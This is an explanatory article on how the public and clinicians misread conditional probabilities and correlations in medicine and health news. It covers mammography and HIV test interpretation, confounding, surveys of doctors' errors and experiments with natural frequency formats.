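# Teaching the public about conditional probability and causation, and whether it improves decisions about medicine and food

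## The two errors, and what it would mean for teaching to work

Statistical literacy is the ability to understand numbers about uncertain things, such as a medical test result, the benefit of a drug or a newspaper's claim about the risk of a food. Research in psychology and medicine has long documented two errors in how people interpret such numbers. People confuse the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. They also assume that when two things occur together, one causes the other. These errors can matter when someone receives a screening result or wonders whether a supplement helped.

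The correct reasoning takes an hour or two to explain, which makes teaching an obvious remedy. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, a review in the journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, recommends that schools start teaching it to children early, using real problems instead of coins and dice. The review also attributes much of the confusion to pamphlets, websites and even medical journals that make benefits look big and harms look small. People will still meet such numbers after the lesson, so it is an open question whether they can still do the reasoning months later, whether they use it outside the classroom, and whether they then make better decisions about screening, treatments, diet and supplements.

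### What a positive test result means

A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A given that B is true. It can be very different from P(B|A). Everyone who wins a lottery has bought a ticket, so P(ticket|win) is 100%, while P(win|ticket) is close to zero. Hardly anyone confuses the two with lotteries, but in less familiar matters people often mistake P(A|B) for P(B|A), an error known as the transposed conditional.

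Forensic scientists use the term for the error of mistaking the probability of the DNA findings if the suspect is innocent for the probability that the suspect is innocent. The error is also called the prosecutor's fallacy, although according to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* defenders, judges and journalists commit it just as often. Psychologists call it the inverse fallacy or the conversion error, among other names. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* lists studies in which researchers make the same mistake with p-values.

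Four quantities describe a medical test in use. The base rate is how common the disease is in the group being tested. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, P(positive|ill). The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease who test positive, P(positive|well). Many sources instead give the specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive test who have the disease, P(ill|positive). Patients want to know the positive predictive value, but a person who transposes the conditional mistakes the sensitivity for it.

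Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value from the other three. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, work it through for mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer, with a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%:

P(ill|positive) = P(ill) × P(positive|ill) ÷ [P(ill) × P(positive|ill) + P(well) × P(positive|well)]

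= 0.01 × 0.90 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The numerator is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive. The denominator is the share of all women who test positive, whether or not they have cancer. This is Bayesian reasoning, which combines a base rate with new evidence to reach an updated probability.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test picks up 9 of them. Of the 990 women without cancer, 9%, or about 89, also test positive.

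| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Negative test | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 women with a positive test, 9 have cancer, which is again about 9%. Counts like these, all from one imagined group, are called natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, so the reader can skip most of the multiplication.

People do not expect the large gap between 90% and 9%. Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*, report that most untrained people answer 70 or 80% to a close variant of the problem whose correct answer is about 8%. They also note that the two conditional probabilities are equal, and confusing them harmless, only if illness and positive results are equally common. In the example, 1% of women have cancer and nearly 10% test positive, so the two probabilities differ by a factor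 of about ten.

A positive test is still strong evidence of cancer, even though cancer remains unlikely. A woman with cancer is ten times as likely to test positive as a woman without it, and a positive result raises a woman's chance of having cancer from 1% to 9%. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* offers a philosophical account of the error based on this difference, in which people who are asked how likely the disease is instead answer how strong the evidence is.

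If the same test is given to 1,000 women from a group in which 10% have cancer, perhaps because all of them have found a lump, it detects 90 of the 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 81 of the 900 healthy women. Of the 171 positive results, 90 are correct, or about 53%. The sensitivity and false-positive rate haven't changed, but the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer has risen from one in eleven to about one in two.

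*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) treats sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, and predictive values as features of the test in a particular population, though it notes that sensitivity and specificity can also vary somewhat in practice. Its example comes from 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. PSA density (the level of a prostate protein in the blood, divided by the size of the gland) flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it. Only 26% of the flagged men had the cancer, compared with 23% of the whole group, so a positive result barely changed a man's chance of having it. A man who mistook the 98% for that chance would have been badly misled.

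The round numbers for mammography are close to those seen in practice. Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, analysed 458,175 screening examinations with three-dimensional mammography in the United States between 2011 and 2018. Sensitivity was 87.4% and the false-positive rate was 7.8%. For every 1,000 examinations, radiologists judged 83 abnormal and found 5.8 cancers, so about 7% of the abnormal results were cancer.

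In England, a larger share of the women called back have cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that the national programme referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24, and 16,677 of them, or 24%, had cancer. Part of the reason is that English clinics call back fewer women, about 35 in every 1,000 judging by the programme's totals. They also find more cancers per round, with 9.0 per 1,000 women in 2024–25 according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). England invites women every three years, and most of the American women had had a mammogram more recently than that, so there are probably more cancers to find in each English round. A woman who wants to know what her recall letter means therefore needs figures for the programme that sent it.

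### When two things go together

Someone with a cold takes a remedy and feels better within the week. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, trace much of the belief in homeopathy to this sequence: the pill, the recovery, the conclusion that the pill works. What the sequence lacks is any information about people who took nothing. The usual measure of the link between a treatment and an outcome, the contingency, puts them back in:

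contingency = P(outcome|treatment) − P(outcome|no treatment)

Suppose that 100 people catch a cold and 80 of them take the remedy.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Took nothing | 15 | 5 | 20 |

A causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when the outcome is equally likely without it. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) showed Spanish secondary-school pupils the records of fictitious patients and asked how well a drug worked. In these records, 75% of patients recovered after taking the drug and 75% recovered without it. The contingency, which is the difference between the two rates, was 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the records gave no evidence that the drug had any effect.

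People often judge causes fairly accurately, but Matute and colleagues found that the illusion is stronger when the outcome is common anyway and when most people take the treatment. Both increase the number of people who take the treatment and also have the outcome, here the 60 people in the top left cell. Colds and back pain mostly clear up by themselves, so treatments for them can easily seem to work. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* cites correlational studies in which people more prone to the illusion were also worse at spotting fake news and more willing to accept pseudoscience.

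Even a remedy that does nothing can have a contingency above zero. Suppose 200 people have colds, half of them young and half old, and 90% of the young and 50% of the old recover within a week whether or not they take the remedy. If the remedy is more popular with the young, the 100 people who take it might be 80 young and 20 old, and 82 of them will recover. The 100 who don't take it are then 20 young and 80 old, and 58 will recover. The remedy appears to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points, although it has no effect. This is called confounding, where two things are linked because a third thing, here age, affects both. Martínez and colleagues teach it with the example of a farmer who tries a fertiliser in rainy Bilbao and compares the result with an unfertilised plot in the Sahara.

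Correlations mislead in other ways too. In reverse causation, the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. People with painful joints buy joint supplements, for example, so a survey may find more pain among the buyers. Selection distorts a comparison through how people come to be included, as when a seller collects reviews only from customers who reordered. Luck can also make a useless remedy look effective. If five people take one for a condition from which 75% recover, all five will recover nearly one time in four.

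Nobody observes causation directly. *When Success Is Not Enough* explains that people infer it from contingency, and that the inference is sound unless some third factor interferes. A randomised trial prevents this by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. If a coin toss assigns each of the 200 people with colds to a group, each group will have about 50 young and 50 old people. About 70% will recover in both groups, and the 24-point difference will disappear. Random assignment balances age and also causes that no one has measured. It also rules out reverse causation, since symptoms no longer determine who takes the remedy. Chance can still affect the results, though it matters less as the groups grow, and selection can return if many people drop out.

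Few people will ever run a trial to test a cold treatment on themselves. But a lesson can teach them to respond to a claim about a treatment by asking what happened to the people who went without it, and who or what decided which people got it.

### The missing part of the comparison

The cancer table and the remedy table have the same shape, and Neth and colleagues show that predictive values, contingencies and measures of risk all come from reading such a table in one direction or another. Someone who transposes the conditional reads down the cancer column, 9 of 10, when the question concerns the row of positive tests, 9 of 98. This leaves out the 89 healthy women with false alarms. Someone who credits the remedy reads only the top row, 60 of 80, and ignores the row below. Both errors overlook the unremarkable cases, the people without the disease or without the treatment.

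The mammography problem includes all the numbers needed to solve it, so a learner only has to rearrange them. The causal question usually comes with half of the table missing, and even a full table may not show a confounder. Teaching someone to master Bayes' rule could therefore leave them no better at judging a supplement.

Newspaper reports of risk often leave out another part of the comparison, the starting risk. A relative risk gives a change as a percentage of the starting risk, while an absolute risk gives the number of people the change affects. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* uses the example of the claim that mammography screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. In absolute terms, one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of the disease, which implies a fall from 4 deaths to 3. Both figures are true, but the 25% leaves out the starting risk, much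 as the transposed conditional leaves out the base rate. A reader who doesn't know that only 4 women in 1,000 would have died of the disease without screening can easily think the benefit is much larger than it is.

### Five levels of success

A lesson on these topics can succeed at five levels, and a good result at one is weak evidence for the next. The easiest level is solving the kind of problem taught, right after the class. Even this needs a check, because pupils who learn to answer "it doesn't work" to everything would do well when tested on a useless drug. Martínez and colleagues therefore included a drug that did work, raising recovery from 12.5% to 75%, and pupils who had taken their workshop rated it about as highly as those who had not.

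Solving new problems later is harder because it requires both transfer and retention. Transfer is the use of what one has learned on problems or in settings that the teaching did not cover. Retention is the part of the immediate gain that remains at a later test. Studies often measure only one of them. Feufel and colleagues tested transfer by training medical students on diagnostic tests and then asking them about poisonous mushrooms and choir members, but they asked at the end of the same session. Martínez and colleagues tested both by waiting six months and replacing the patients with hostile aliens, whom an injection might or might not make harmless.

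Researchers usually report such results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Spanish workshop had an effect of 0.48 on the task with the useless drug straight away, and 0.27 on the task with the aliens six months later. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil from the workshop judged more accurately than about 68% of pupils without it at first, and about 61% six months later. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Some of the benefit therefore lasted, but the two groups' scores still overlapped a great deal.

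Judging real claims is different from doing an exercise. An advertisement or headline isn't labeled as a problem about conditional probability, it rarely gives the base rate or the results for an untreated group, and the reader may want its claim to be true. The reader has to notice that a number is missing before any method can help.

The next measure is whether people decide differently. NHS England ran a national campaign to raise attendance at breast screening, and attendance is a fair measure of whether such a campaign worked, but a poor measure of teaching. NHS England itself notes that screening leads some women to treatment for slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them, so two women who understand the figures equally well may reasonably choose differently. A better standard is informed choice, which means a choice made with adequate knowledge and in line with the person's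 own values, whichever option they choose. However, an informed choice does not prove that the person has learned to reason. A decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of the options for one specific choice, can produce an informed choice by doing the arithmetic for the reader, who may be no better able to reason about the next test.

Teaching is meant to leave people better off, but that is nearly impossible to show by counting deaths prevented. Suppose that screening saves one woman in 1,000 from dying of breast cancer, and that a powerful lesson changes the decision of one woman in ten, all in the same direction. Breast cancer deaths would then change by one for every 10,000 women taught. With a starting risk of 4 in 1,000, a trial would need several million women in each group to detect that change reliably. To find out whether lessons help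 people, researchers have to measure outcomes that affect more of them, such as anxiety, regret about a decision, or money spent on supplements that do nothing.

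## Surveys of how often doctors, patients and news readers make these errors

Researchers have mostly measured the two errors by asking people questions that have a known answer. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys reported how 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals answered one such question. It asked for the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Assuming that the test misses nobody, the one ill person in 1,000 tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 healthy people. The chance is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

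Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 with a group of 61 doctors, other hospital staff and medical students. Fourteen answered correctly, including six of the 25 senior physicians, according to *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, an article in *Science News*. The most common answer was again 95%. People who gave it probably transposed the conditional. The question says that 5% of healthy people test positive, and they seem to have read it as saying that 5% of people who test positive are healthy.

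### The "95 out of 100 physicians"

The best-known figure in this literature is that 95 out of 100 American physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75% when given a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of about 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. The correct answer is about 8%. An article from the Association for Psychological Science and *Explaining computation of predictive values* (Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues, 2004) both present this as a finding about screening mammograms, and the figure also appears in lecture slides at UC San Diego.

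The figure of 95 out of 100 comes from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982), a chapter about a different patient, a woman with a breast lump whose doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. The figure was Eddy's approximate count from his own informal sample, so it is best treated as one physician's impression of his colleagues, though later surveys have broadly supported it.

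A 1990s study by the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer provides firmer evidence. They tested 48 German doctors with an average of 14 years' experience. According to an article from the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German association that follows genetic technology, 18 worked in university hospitals, 16 in other hospitals and 14 in their own practices. Half of the doctors received the mammography problem as probabilities, with a base rate of 0.8%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 7%. The correct answer is about 9%. Of these 24 doctors, eight answered 90%, eight gave a figure between 50% and 80%, and eight said 10% or less.

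The eight who answered 90% had repeated the sensitivity, but this was not the usual mistake. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that, over all the problems in the study, doctors who worked with probabilities were right in only 10% of cases, and that they did much better with natural frequencies. Only 19% of their answers simply gave the sensitivity, according to Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998), in *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients*, so most of the wrong answers came from some other confusion or from guessing.

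### Estimates before and after a test

These questions supply every number, but a practising doctor has to know or guess the base rate. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, therefore described patients and asked for the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They invited 723 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care, and 553 answered every question. One patient was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms and no particular risk of breast cancer. Another was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating.

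The table gives the median estimates, with the range that an expert panel took from published research in brackets.

| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart (stress test) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
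| Urinary infection (urine culture) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every estimate is too high, but the reasons differ. The panel's evidence implies that a positive mammogram is 13 to 33 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. A doctor who starts at 5% and applies that ratio correctly will get between 41% and 63%, and the median answer was 50%. Individual doctors varied a great deal, and the typical one gave a positive mammogram somewhat too much weight. But most of the error came from the starting estimate, which was about twenty times too high, so a lesson on Bayes' rule would do little for a doctor who doesn't know the base rate.

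With the stress test, by contrast, the doctors gave a positive result far too much weight. It should have raised their estimate from 10% to about 20%, but they said 70%.

Morgan and colleagues also asked a version of the 1978 question, this time stating that the test's sensitivity was 100%. The median answer was again 95%. Anyone who had mistaken the sensitivity for the answer would have said 100%, so most people apparently misread the false-positive rate.

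Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for Istanbul and received answers from 414 family physicians, about two thirds of those working in five districts. They too answered 95% to the abstract question. Their median estimate of the chance of cancer after a positive cervical smear was 50%, while the figure based on evidence was 0.14%. For Covid-19 after a positive PCR test, they answered 99%, much closer to the correct figure of about 95%.

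The answers that surveys count as correct can themselves be doubtful. Ataç and colleagues put the chance of Covid-19 after a negative PCR test at 0.04% for a patient whose chance beforehand was about 50%. That would require a test that misses fewer than one infection in 2,000, and real PCR tests miss far more. The physicians' answer of 50% was surely too high, but by less than the 0.04% figure suggests.

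Doctors' estimates are not always far from the evidence. In *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, 133 hospital doctors put the baseline chance of this complication at 20%, compared with 16% in the evidence. Only 26% of the doctors invited had replied, so doctors in general may be less accurate than this result suggests.

### What HIV counsellors told a client

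Doctors may be more careful when advising a patient than when answering a questionnaire. To find out what counsellors tell clients, Gigerenzer and colleagues sent a member of their team to 20 public health centres in Germany, where he asked for HIV counselling without revealing that he was doing research. He described himself as a heterosexual man with no known risk. The researchers estimated that about 1 in 10,000 such men had the virus, and that the full testing procedure would give a false positive for about 1 in 10,000 uninfected men. If 10,000 such men took the test, two would test positive and one of the two would be infected, so a positive result meant a 50% chance of infection.

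Eighteen counsellors answered the client's question about how likely he was to be infected if he tested positive. Ten told him that infection would be 100% certain, and another five put the chance at 99.9% or more. Eight counsellors made the error of the transposed conditional, giving the same figure for this chance as for the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that an infected person tests positive. Five others wrongly believed that repeated testing had eliminated false positives, and reasoned correctly from that belief that a positive result would be conclusive. Only one counsellor explained that false positives make up a larger share of positive results in low-risk groups.

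Some counsellors contradicted themselves without noticing. One physician put the base rate of infection at 0.1% and said that the sensitivity, specificity and chance of infection after a positive result were all 99.9%. By his own figures, testing 1,000 men would give about one true positive and one false positive, so the chance of infection after a positive result would be about 50%.

The 50% figure was a rough estimate. Published false-positive rates ranged from 1.3%, in a blind check of laboratories, to well below 0.1%. None of these rates justified telling a low-risk man that a positive result was certain to be correct.

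Gigerenzer and colleagues sent their results to every counselling centre in Germany, with advice on how to explain the test. Sixteen years later, Prinz, Feufel and colleagues (2015), in *What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance*, repeated the visits at 32 randomly chosen centres. Of the 30 counsellors who answered questions, 18 still said that a positive result meant certain infection. Because the tests had improved, about 25 of every 26 low-risk men who tested positive now had the virus, so this claim was much less misleading than before. Prinz and colleagues report that only one counsellor gave the correct chance, but they accepted only answers between 94% and 98%, so a counsellor who said 99% was counted as wrong.

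Many clients share the belief that an HIV test result is absolutely certain. Prinz and colleagues cite a representative survey of 1,000 German adults in which 63% believed this. When researchers questioned 184 people in an American clinic's waiting room about other tests, their answers were much the same whether the disease was common or rare and whether the test was accurate or inaccurate. People who had had the disease knew only slightly more about it.

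### "Most patients in hospital are vaccinated"

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people took the news that most hospital patients with the disease were vaccinated as proof that the vaccines didn't work. But most patients could be vaccinated even if the vaccines worked very well, for example in a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults where 90% are vaccinated.

| | Adults | In hospital | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
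| Over 50, vaccinated | 54,000 | 81 | 0.15% |
| Over 50, unvaccinated | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| 50 or under, vaccinated | 36,000 | 9 | 0.025% |
| 50 or under, unvaccinated | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% |
| All vaccinated | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| All unvaccinated | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

Of the 140 patients, 90 (64%) are vaccinated. This proportion, P(vaccinated|in hospital), is high mainly because nearly everyone in the town is vaccinated. Someone deciding whether to have the vaccine needs to compare P(in hospital|vaccinated), which is 0.1%, with P(in hospital|unvaccinated), which is 0.5%.

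Even that comparison understates the vaccine's effect because of confounding. Older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to become seriously ill. Vaccinated people have a 90% lower risk within each age group but only an 80% lower risk in the totals, so a reader who avoids the transposed conditional can still underestimate the effect.

### Reading a cause into a correlation

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues (2015) approached people in restaurants and gave them short descriptions of research, for example on video games and aggression in the playground. In some versions the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, and in others they had only surveyed them. Participants then chose the conclusions they thought the research supported. Across three scenarios, 63% drew a causal conclusion from the non-experimental version, about as many as did from the experimental one. They also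 preferred the causal direction that common sense suggests, so more concluded that games make children aggressive than that aggressive children play more games.

The comparison between versions is more informative than the 63%, because people often use causal language loosely and some participants may have ticked a causal statement without meaning much by it. Even so, if the research design had mattered to participants, they should have drawn causal conclusions more often from the experiment than from the survey.

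Xiong and colleagues (2020) told online participants that students who ate breakfast more than four times a week had a grade average of about 3.5, and that the others averaged about 3.0. Between 67% and 76%, depending on how the researchers displayed the data, agreed that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often. About 85% agreed with the weaker statement that students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades. Here too the error rate is hard to estimate, since someone who already believes that breakfast helps concentration could accept the causal claim for that reason, not because of the data.

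Far fewer people go wrong when a teacher has just explained the distinction and asks about it directly. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (Myint and colleagues, 2018) reports a quiz question given to more than 20,000 students on an online data analysis course. The question described a survey that found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer, and asked what type of analysis this was. Among the roughly 5,000 students given one set of answer options, 17% of those who saw the plain description called the analysis causal. Other students saw an extra sentence about the carcinogens in cigarette smoke, and 32% of them called it causal, although the sentence didn't change how the study was done. The result was similar when the course ran again.

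Smoking does cause lung cancer, so these students were right about the link but misread what the study showed. The extra sentence might have had less effect if the study had been about a link that nobody already believed in. Still, most health news includes this kind of explanation, which can make a correlation sound like a causal finding.

Researchers and press officers often exaggerate causal claims before journalists are involved. Lee and colleagues (2019), for example, found that more optimistic people lived longer and wrote in a leading scientific journal that optimism "promotes health and longevity", though good health may also make people optimistic. Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases about health research from British universities and found exaggerated causal claims in 33%. About 81% of the news stories based on these exaggerated releases also exaggerated, compared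 with 18% of the stories based on the other releases. This correlation may arise because press officers mislead journalists, but both are probably also tempted to exaggerate some of the same findings.

Haber and colleagues (2018) looked at the health studies shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, along with the news articles about them. Their reviewers judged that 34% of the studies and 48% of the news articles used causal language too strong for the evidence. Widely shared articles are not typical of health journalism and may be more sensational, but they are the ones that most people see.

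### From a wrong estimate to a wrong decision

*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* lists serious consequences for health among the effects of statistical illiteracy, but these are harder to show than the illiteracy itself. After an abnormal mammogram, the usual next step is further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, whether the doctor thinks the chance of cancer is 9% or 90%. The estimate matters more for what the doctor tells the woman while she waits.

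Morgan and colleagues also asked the practitioners which patients they would treat. After a positive urine culture, 71% would give antibiotics to the man with foul-smelling urine, when his chance of an infection was at most 8%. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat for heart disease, when the chance of it was at most 11%. Even after a negative X-ray, 73% would give antibiotics for suspected pneumonia.

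Some of these choices may be reasonable. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, point out that a decision depends on costs as well as on probability. If r is the harm of leaving an ill person untreated divided by the harm of treating someone who isn't ill, treatment is worthwhile when

P(ill) > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

After a negative X-ray, the patient with suspected pneumonia still had a 10–19% chance of having it. Treating her makes sense if missing pneumonia is at least four to nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, depending on the exact chance, and many doctors would say it is. For the man with the urine culture, missing an infection would have to be at least 11 times as bad as treating him unnecessarily. That is harder to defend, since he had no symptoms of infection beyond the smell, and antibiotics have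 side effects and encourage resistance.

Nixon and colleagues also suggest that doctors' estimates of how likely a disease is may partly reflect how bad it would be to miss it. If so, teaching doctors to estimate more accurately might not change what they prescribe. The survey can't show whether it would, because it recorded what doctors intended to prescribe, not what they prescribed, and doctors who had already decided to treat may have named a high probability to match. A convincing test would be to correct the estimates of a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their prescriptions with those of the other doctors.

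The surveys of causal reasoning are even weaker evidence about behaviour. Respondents risk nothing by agreeing that breakfast improves grades, and agreeing may not change what they eat.

Suicide is the gravest harm that writers on this subject attribute to misread tests. Gigerenzer and colleagues open their HIV article with the story that seven of 22 Florida blood donors killed themselves after learning that they had tested positive. They took the story from a 1996 medical textbook by Stine, and its original source is a remark by the Florida politician Lawton Chiles at an AIDS conference in 1987. The published accounts go back no further and give no names, dates or medical records.

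Most importantly, the story also doesn't say whether any of the seven was free of the virus. The donors had tested positive on ELISA, the first and less reliable stage of HIV testing, so some false positives are likely. But the speech doesn't mention a confirmatory test, so it can't show that a false positive led to a death. Telling donors about an unconfirmed positive would also have been unusual. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Notices of Positive AIDS Tests Urged*, most blood banks in 1986 chose not to, though an expert panel was urging them to start.

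Seven suicides among 22 people would be extraordinary in any case. Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves cite research in which people with HIV had 1.35 to 36 times the usual risk of suicide. The usual risk is around one in 10,000 a year, so even the highest figure implies less than one death a year among 200 people. Yet the same article later goes further, saying that a misinformed client might have contemplated suicide "as many have before".

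A young man from Dallas, whose case the *Chicago Tribune* reported in 1993, is a more likely example of real harm. After a positive result on a routine HIV test, he became depressed, thought about suicide and moved to California. About 18 months later, a doctor there made him retake the test, and it was negative. A counsellor who told him that false positives occur might have sent him straight away for a second test, which could have corrected the mistake. This is a single newspaper story, so it doesn't show how often such cases happen.

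## Experiments that change how the numbers are presented

In the 1990s, German doctors worked on a problem about bowel cancer. Of the 24 who saw counts, 16 found the right answer, compared with 1 of the 24 who saw percentages (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015, *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*). Nobody had taught either group a method. If changing the format helps this much, rewriting leaflets might work better than teaching readers.

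### Three ways to write the same numbers

Many of these experiments use a close variant of the earlier mammography problem, and its facts can take three forms.

| | Percentages | Normalised frequencies | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who have cancer | 1% | 10 of every 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Women with cancer who test positive | 80% | 800 of every 1,000 | 8 of the 10 |
| Women without cancer who test positive | 9.6% | 96 of every 1,000 | 95 of the 990 |

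Applying Bayes' rule to percentages takes a subtraction, two multiplications, an addition and a division. With natural frequencies, the reader adds the 8 true positives to the 95 false positives and answers "8 out of 103", or about 8%. Whoever prepared the counts has already done the subtraction and both multiplications.

Normalised frequencies look like counts, but each refers to a different group of 1,000. Someone who adds the 800 and the 96 as if they came from the same group gets 800 out of 896, or 89%, which is further from the truth than the 80% that comes from transposing the conditional. The right answer requires the same multiplications as before. Hoffrage and colleagues therefore insist that a count such as "1 of 10" is a natural frequency only when it is part of the breakdown of a single group.

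Confusion over the term "natural frequencies" has led to contradictory advice. In 2011 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that people understand natural frequencies better than probabilities. In the same year an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to present the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer (2011) attributes the contradiction to differing definitions. He and Hoffrage had used the term for joint counts of two events, such as the number of people who have a disease and test positive, so the number of patients in 1,000 who get a side effect doesn't qualify.

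### How much counts help

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) tested natural frequencies on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved 15 problems, on subjects from mammograms to taxis, in two versions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was exact, apart from rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students were right 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. They also transposed the conditional less often with natural frequencies. The share of answers that repeated the sensitivity, or its equivalent in the other problems, fell from 15% to 8%.

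A second experiment, with 15 students in Konstanz, compared "the probability of breast cancer is 1%" with "1% of women have breast cancer". The students gave 66 correct solutions with the first wording and 60 with the second, so referring to groups of women instead of one woman's chances didn't help by itself.

The Salzburg students worked under good conditions, since they were paid and spent about five minutes on each of the first 15 problems. Results elsewhere are lower. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles in 2017. On average, 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so most answers were still wrong even with natural frequencies.

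Weber and colleagues found that many of those people went wrong by turning the counts back into probabilities and then struggling with the harder calculation. The researchers relate this to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick to a familiar method when a simpler one is available.

The benefit of presenting numbers as counts also varies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those already good with numbers. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, found that counts had a smaller advantage when both groups also had pictures.

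Hoffrage and colleagues cite a study of 160 gynaecologists in which correct answers rose from 21% with probabilities to 87% with natural frequencies. But Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, explains that the doctors reached 87% after being trained to translate probabilities into counts. The rise therefore shows what a course can achieve and doesn't measure the effect of the format alone.

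### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the effect by evolution. For most of human history, they argue, people learned how often things go together by meeting one case after another. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century, too recently for the mind to have adapted to them. They imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients. Ten had a disease, and 8 of those ten had a symptom that also appeared in 95 of the other 990. To judge how likely a new patient with the symptom is to have the disease, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95.

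The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed a specialised mental mechanism that works on counts but not on the probability of a single event. When they rewrote the 1978 Harvard question in counts, 72% of people solved it, as Johnson and Tubau (2015) report in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*.

The rival explanation is that counts make it easier to see that one group is part of another. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 103 women with a positive test, and a reader who sees this knows to divide 8 by 103. On this view, any format that shows how the groups fit together should help, whether or not it uses counts of people. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested the idea by describing a single patient's "chances", such as 3 chances out of 10 of showing a symptom, and found that people could reason well with such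 numbers.

Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, object that chances out of ten are counts under another name. Brase had asked people how they understood the "chances", and those who thought of them as counts did better than those who thought of them as probabilities, although the numbers and the arithmetic were identical. But this is a correlation, and people good at mathematics may be more likely both to think in counts and to get the answer right.

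Brase's experiments with pictures are better evidence for the evolutionary view. Rows of icons, which resemble countable people, helped more than overlapping circles, even though circles are a standard way to draw sets. But other researchers found that pictures made no difference.

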